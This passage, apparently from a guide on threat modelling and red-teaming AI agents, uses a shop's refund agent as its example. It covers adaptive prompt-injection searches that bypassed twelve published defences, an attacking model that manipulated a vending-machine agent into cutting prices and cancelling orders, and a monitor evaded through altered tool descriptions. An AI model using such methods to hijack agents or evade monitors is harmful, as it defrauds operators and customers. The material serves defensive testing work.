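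Here the operator leads and the attacker follows. Write d for a defence, BR(d) for the set of attacks that would suit the attacker best against it, and cost(d, a) for what the operator loses under attack a, including false blocks. The operator looks for the d that minimises

maximum over a in BR(d) of cost(d, a).

The maximum matters only when several attacks suit the attacker equally well. This version uses the pessimistic convention, in which the attacker then picks the attack that hurts the operator most. The optimistic convention, in which the attacker picks the one that hurts the operator least, is hard to justify in security.

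*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies the idea to single replies. In each round the defender commits to an answer, and the attacker reads it and writes the next prompt. The defender loses one point for a jailbreak and nothing for a refusal. A softened answer avoids an immediate loss but keeps the game going, so the defender may still lose later. Operators choose rules more often than single replies, so it is more useful for them to treat the whole defence as the leader's move.

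The model requires the operator to guess the attacker's costs and gains. It also assumes that the attacker finds the best response, although real attacking programs often don't. Attackers may not even know what the defence is. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) points out that a follower usually sees individual actions, not the probabilities behind them. If the shop sent a random tenth of all claims to the clerk, an attacker would have to estimate that fraction from experience. The operator is not really committed to its defence either, since it will change it after a bad month. The game is therefore best suited to comparing a few concrete options under cautious assumptions, and the answer may change with the operator's guesses.

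### Responses for the support agent

The shop considers two stateful rules. Both keep records by order rather than by email address, because an attacker can get a new address for free but has to pay for a new order.

- **Mail limit.** After three unsuccessful mails about a refund for the same order, the clerk takes over that order.
- **Message check.** The clerk reviews a refund if the order's gift message closely resembles the message on an order that the shop has already refunded.

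It assumes each rule unnecessarily sends one genuine claim a week to the clerk. At 5 euros per claim, that comes to 260 euros a year per rule.

The next step is to work out how the attackers would respond. If every mail has the same chance of success, an opportunist who succeeds 12 percent of the time with 40 mails would succeed about 1 percent of the time with three. The mail limit does nothing against the fraud group, whose planted gift messages need only one mail per order. With the message check in place, the group's 5-euro test order uses up the one refund it can get without a review, so planting text is no longer profitable.

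But the group could then switch to persuasive mails. It could place seven test orders, send 20 trial mails about each, and reuse any successful wording for 13 large orders. If that wording works half the time, the group would expect to earn about 75 euros and cost the shop about 235 euros. The group does not already do this because it can expect to earn more, 121 euros, from gift messages today. With both rules in force, it could expect no more than about 6 euros from a month's work, and the shop assumes that it would go elsewhere.

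| Defence | Opportunists, 30 a year | Fraud groups, 2 a year | False blocks | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 360 euros | 520 euros | 0 euros | 880 euros |
| Mail limit only | 30 euros | 520 euros | 260 euros | 810 euros |
| Message check only | 360 euros | 470 euros | 260 euros | 1,090 euros |
| Both rules | 30 euros | 0 euros | 520 euros | 550 euros |

The message check alone is worse than doing nothing, because the group changes its method and the shop also pays for the false blocks. An analyst who assumed the group would give up would have valued the check at 620 euros and preferred it to the mail limit. Only the two rules together make a clear difference. Having the clerk decide every refund would also work, but at ten claims a day it would cost over 18,000 euros a year.

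The ranking depends on the cost of a false block. If each one cost more than about 8 euros instead of 5, the shop would do best to add neither rule. The table also assumes that the message check recognises the group's text whenever it appears again. If the group rewords the text, a large order after a successful test remains profitable on average unless the check catches at least 47 percent of the new versions. Many gift messages from honest customers are also nearly identical, so the check has to ignore ordinary birthday wishes or it will produce far more than one false alarm a week.

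Both rules give the clerk more work, which would help an attacker who wants to block the service, so refund reviews should go into a separate queue from ordinary tickets. The shop also deletes its records after 90 days, so an attacker can wait that long and start again with no history on record, unless the shop keeps the number of failed claims and a compressed form of the gift message for as long as an order can still be refunded.

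## Testing the threat model and revising it

The shop has filled in every part of its threat model. It has adopted both the mail limit and the message check, and its order system now shows delivery details only to the account that placed the order. A tester should be able to see from each row of the model what to set up. A row without a test condition is probably too vague.

| Part | The shop's threat model | Test condition |
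|---|---|---|
| Goals | An undeserved refund, another customer's address, or long waits for genuine customers | Staff make claims they know to be false, create a test customer whose address they know, and measure waiting times on a copy of the system |
| Knowledge | The attacker has read the refund policy and the filter's documentation, but does not know the filter's settings | The attacking program gets both documents. In a second round it also gets the agent's instructions |
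| Resources | Opportunist: 1 order, 2 accounts, 40 mails in 10 days. Fraud group: 20 orders, 20 accounts, 600 mails in 30 days | The program stops at these limits |
| Strategy | The opportunist changes the false claim after each reply. The group places a 5-euro test order and buys more only if the refund arrives | Some campaigns follow this strategy, and others leave the program free to choose |
| Defender's responses | A clerk takes over after three unsuccessful mails about a refund and reviews repeated gift messages | Both rules stay on, and a clerk handles the tickets |
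| Expected loss per year | 30 euros from 30 opportunists, nothing from fraud groups, 520 euros from false blocks | Staff count undeserved refunds per campaign and genuine claims that the rules delay |

The shop can also use the expected loss to decide how many campaigns to run. It assumed that the mail limit would cut an opportunist's chance of success from 12 to 1 percent. Against opportunists alone, the limit saves money only if that chance is below about 3.3 percent. At that rate, opportunists would still take 100 euros a year, and the 260 euros that false blocks cost would cancel out what the limit saves. If the shop runs 89 campaigns and none succeeds, it can rule out a rate of 3.3 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, but 50 campaigns would be too few.

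The 1 percent figure assumes that every mail has the same chance of success. The shop can check this without a new test by looking up which mail got the refund in each of the six earlier successful campaigns. If all six refunds came within the first three mails, the limit would have stopped none of them.

### The attack loop

Most automated attacks repeat four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update:

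1. The program proposes one or more inputs.
2. It sends them to the target and scores the results.
3. It selects the most promising inputs.
4. It updates whatever it will use to write the next ones, such as its pool of candidates or the attacking model's own parameters.

A reader judging an automated test should first check how it scores attempts. If the score records only success or failure, the program has no basis for choosing among attempts until one succeeds. In their search, Nasr and colleagues therefore used a second language model to read the target's output and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. For example, if an attacker is emailing a shop's AI agent to get a refund, a message that makes the agent ask for a photograph of the damage has come closer than one that triggers an automatic reply.

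Test results also depend on whether the attacking program can see its earlier attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gave one attacking model a series of queries in which it could build on earlier results, and compared this with the same number of independent attempts. The series succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. A report of "200 attempts per goal" therefore needs to state whether the attempts were independent or could build on earlier ones.

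An attack program can also raise its score without achieving its goal. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the program had to make a model produce a particular phrase. It raised its score by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions, but the researchers learned nothing about the defence from this. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand. A tester should use one measure to guide the search and a separate one to decide whether the attack worked.

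### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used this loop against 12 published defences. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero in tests that used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose programs not adapted to the defence.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request or add safety instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
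| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed in every case (Data Sentinel), 95% with full knowledge (MELON) |

The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign depended heavily on the test. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 2 percent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96 percent of the time.

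The results also depend on the model behind the defence. Against Spotlighting, the search succeeded in 99 percent of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47 percent with GPT-5 Mini. Without a defence, it succeeded in only 75 percent of cases with GPT-5 Mini. Some filters also made the agent much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of its ordinary tasks without a defence but only 39 percent with Protect AI's filter.

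Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence, which is roughly as many as the shop's opportunist can send. The opportunist would probably need more attempts, because the search received more feedback than a customer would.

### People and programs as testers

Nasr and colleagues also compared their search with human contestants in 29 scenarios that both attempted. People succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69 percent with up to 800 queries each. However, hundreds of people took part, and a scenario counted as a human success if any of them succeeded, whereas the search ran only once per scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore already about as good as a single skilled person in 2025.

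By July 2026 the best automated attackers had improved considerably. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a range of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker was rewarded for each valid attack, and the defenders for resisting it and finishing their original task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a success rate of 84 percent for the model and 13 percent for people in contest scenarios against GPT-5.1.

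OpenAI compared average success rates, while the earlier study measured whether anyone in a large group succeeded, so the 13 percent does not contradict the earlier 100 percent. Practice against the target explains part of GPT-Red's lead. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it could not query the target before writing its attack, and much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

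One of OpenAI's tests closely resembles an attack on the shop. GPT-Red received a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, along with a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. Because GPT-Red practised in the simulation, the live agent's log would have shown only the final attack.

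Public contests still provide the most evidence about human attackers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a contest on Gray Swan's Arena platform in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts. Between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but contestants achieved 13 of 37 goals against it at least once.

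Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports rates of 0.3 to 11.4 percent for 24 models in the Arena's contest of 16 to 27 November 2026. The models and tasks were different, so the similar ranges do not mean that models have stopped improving. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in an interview that developers had made their models substantially more robust since 2024, when skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the best ones within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). He added that fewer people now have the skill and the will to attack the best models. A contest with few successes may therefore reflect a shortage of good attackers as well as better defences.

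The shop can use a program to run its repeated campaigns, since no member of staff will write hundreds of false claims with equal care. It should also give a few people a day or two to probe the system however they choose and look for routes that the program was not set up to try.

### A test with both kinds of adaptive attacker

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) shows why a test needs both attackers who know the defence and attackers who learn from replies. It describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against limits in the user's request, such as a named recipient for an email. The monitor also steps in when the agent makes far more calls than it did in similar past tasks. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues tested it on telecom tasks with four kinds of attack.

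| Attack | Knows the defence | Learns from this target | Success | Success after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own attacks | No | No | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| One handwritten attack | Yes | No | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PAIR | Yes | Yes | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Evolutionary search | Yes | Yes | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The handwritten attack did worse than attacks written without knowledge of the defence, perhaps because the benchmark's creators had already refined their attacks against another agent. If Du and colleagues had stopped there, they would have found a success rate of at most 6.4 percent. The two iterative attackers could run the agent up to 200 times per task and see what it did and when the monitor intervened.

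The iterative attackers succeeded only by changing the descriptions of the agent's tools. Once, a false billing rule in a tool description led the agent to tell a customer that they owed $80 instead of $75.89. The threat model had included the assumption that nobody could alter these descriptions. Du and colleagues added a step that restores them from a trusted copy, then reran both searches from the start. Replaying the old attacks would have shown only that those texts no longer worked.

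The assumption about tool descriptions is reasonable for the shop, whose staff write them, but less so for an agent that loads tools from outside suppliers. The 1.2 percent may not apply to other kinds of task, because on the same benchmark the standard attacks averaged a 16.5 percent success rate across all 14 domains, compared with 6.4 percent in telecom. The rival defences faced only attacks that the programs had developed against RATION, so the comparison with them is uneven. Most still did worse than RATION, but a search aimed at each one could have found more effective attacks.

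### Six choices, in order

A tester can make the main decisions in the following order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. Choose the attacking model. It should be the strongest one that the attacker in the profile could rent, download or train. If the developer trained the target against one attacking program, the tester should use a different one.
2. Set the budget. The shop would start with the limits in its two profiles, then run a few longer campaigns to see whether successes are still increasing. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes kept rising almost in proportion to the number of attempts.
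3. Decide what feedback the attacker gets. A realistic test of the shop would show the attacker replies and refunds but no internal records. A second test with full records would show how much the shop relies on keeping them private.
4. Decide whether memory, limits and bans stay on. They should, if the result is meant to describe the live system. A tester who has to switch bans off can still record when each ban would have happened and leave out that account's later successes.
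5. Choose the judges, and use a log instead wherever one can settle the matter.
6. Fix the stopping rule before the first campaign. A team that keeps testing until the result looks good, and then stops, will report too low a rate.

The choice of judges can substantially change the measured success rate. In the contest, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and for most scenarios a language model then judged whether the agent's reply concealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment check. The shop loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the refund, so it should count every undeserved refund as a successful attack.

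How many times an attack has to work also matters. In another challenge, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if a panel of judges decided that it had succeeded in several test cases. That is a sensible way to find reliable methods, but it would underestimate the shop's losses, because the opportunist needs to succeed only once.

### How a test can mislead

| Failure | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
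| The attacker is too weak | The success curve stays flat, however many attempts it makes | Run it against a copy of the target with a known weakness |
| The judge is too lenient | People confirm few of the reported successes | Review a random sample by hand |
| Memory and bans are off | Many successes come after the live system would have stepped in | Repeat the test with everything on |
| The attack set is out of date | Recorded attacks fail, but new ones work | Run a new search against the current version |
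| One attack appears many times | Successful texts are nearly identical | Group similar texts before counting |
| The attacker breaks the rules | Successes use something an outsider cannot change | Reject them, or add the route to the threat model |

A flat curve is hard to interpret because a very strong target would produce one too. The shop could make a copy of its agent that accepts one particular excuse and see whether the attacking program finds it. If the program fails against the copy, its failure against the real agent is very little evidence that the real agent is secure.

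Recorded attacks are useful for checking that an old weakness has not returned, but they may be a poor measure of a new model's robustness. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed about 2,700 successful attacks from the contest, 45 percent worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may be more robust, or the attacks may suit it less well. Results also depended on which model the attacks had originally beaten. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked against Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had beaten Opus worked against other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. A tester who can run only a few recorded attacks should therefore choose ones that beat robust models.

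A large collection of attacks can also be less varied than it looks. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but still found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may be the same attack found repeatedly.

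Success rates per attempt can be misleading even when the judging is correct. In the 2025 contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 percent succeeded with it. The filter probably did not help the attackers. A few skilled people who submitted many variants of a working attack could have produced the difference.

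### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

Nasr and colleagues point out that an experiment can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is robust. Testers can only try hard to break it, and a failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness when the attacker was more likely to find any weakness that existed.

Suppose the shop thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its agent has a certain weakness, and its test program finds nothing. If the program would find the weakness 90 percent of the time, the chance that it exists falls to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2 percent. If the program would find it only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18 percent, even though the two test reports could look identical. The shop can roughly estimate how often its program finds a weakness by testing copies of the agent with planted weaknesses, although these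 may be easier to find than natural ones.

OpenAI's results show that the outcome of a test can depend heavily on which attacks the tester uses. OpenAI reports that only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message, worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on scenarios and strong attacks that they had kept out of its training. On these sets, between 11 and just under 50 percent of the attacks worked.

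### From test results to a claim about risk

An operator can use test results to justify a decision by writing a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) gives an example for a hypothetical AI developer. The developer has testers attack the safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. It then enters this estimate into a quantitative model of how many people would attempt misuse and how many would give up because of the extra effort. The output is an estimate of the remaining risk, which the developer keeps updating after release.

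Similarly, the shop expects fraud groups to go elsewhere because it estimates that they could earn only about 6 euros. Tests of the agent can check that estimate, but they cannot show how a group would respond to such low earnings. A group might still attack the shop to practise for attacks on bigger ones.

Estimates of effort can also become wrong overnight. If an expert publishes an attack that took forty hours to find, the next person can reproduce it in a minute. Continuous updating helps, provided the developer learns of the publication before many attackers do.

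The best-known objections to safety cases come from older industries. In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence of safety, when they should look for evidence that it is unsafe. Charles Haddon-Cave described an example in his official review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people. Those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed that it was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. An operator whose agent has withstood thousands of attacks may easily make the same mistake.

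The method is still useful, but these objections affect how an operator should word its claim. If none of the 89 campaigns succeeds, the shop can claim that opportunists will probably cost it less than 100 euros a year, provided that no more than 30 try and that they are no better than its test program. Someone who doubts the claim then knows which assumptions to question. The shop could also ask someone who gains nothing from a favourable answer to argue against the claim.

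### When to revise

| Trigger | What may change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the target | Success rates, and the attacker's starting belief | Repeat the refund campaigns with a new search |
| A stronger attacking model | Resources and strategy | Rerun both profiles with that model |
| A new tool or data source | Goals and routes | Go through the decision procedure again before release |
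| An incident | Any part of the model | Reproduce the attack and find out why the tests missed it |

A new version of a model can be more or less vulnerable than an earlier one. One-shot persuasion succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. OpenAI reports the opposite change for one class of attack, which succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. A shop that rents its model should therefore ask the supplier to announce updates, and run a small set of tests every week in case the supplier does not.

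An attacker can improve even when the target stays the same. OpenAI built an automated attacker to test its browser agent, Atlas, and noted that the attacker becomes more capable as its underlying models improve. Criminals who build on rented or downloaded models benefit in the same way, so a threat model needs a scheduled review date as well as a list of events that trigger a review.

A new tool can give attackers a goal that nobody had considered. If the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses, an attacker could redirect another customer's parcel, and neither the refund limit nor the mail limit would prevent it. If the shop tests for this only after release, a real attacker could run the first campaign.

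After an incident, the shop should block the text that worked and also revise its threat model. If its log shows a small undeserved refund followed by a run of large orders, the fraud group did not go elsewhere. The shop would then have to change its estimates of the expected loss and the number of campaigns per year, as well as the message check.

### A checklist for someone else's threat model

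- Could two people who read the same logs agree on whether a campaign succeeded?
- Does the target include the filters, tools, account rules and staff, or only the model?
- Does the model separate what the attacker knows at the start from what replies can teach?
- Do attempts, accounts, money and time have figures, and does each figure have a source?
- Can the attacker change plans after a reply? If not, what justifies a fixed list?
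- Do the success rates count attempts or goals, and after how many attempts?
- Did the testers leave the live system's memory, limits and bans on?
- Who checked the judge, and how many successes did they confirm?
- Has the attacking program ever beaten a comparable target?
- Which routes does the model exclude, and who makes sure that attackers cannot use them?
- How many genuine users does the defence turn away?
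- Which test result would have led the operator to make a different decision?
- Which version did the testers attack, when did they do it, and what would make them test again?
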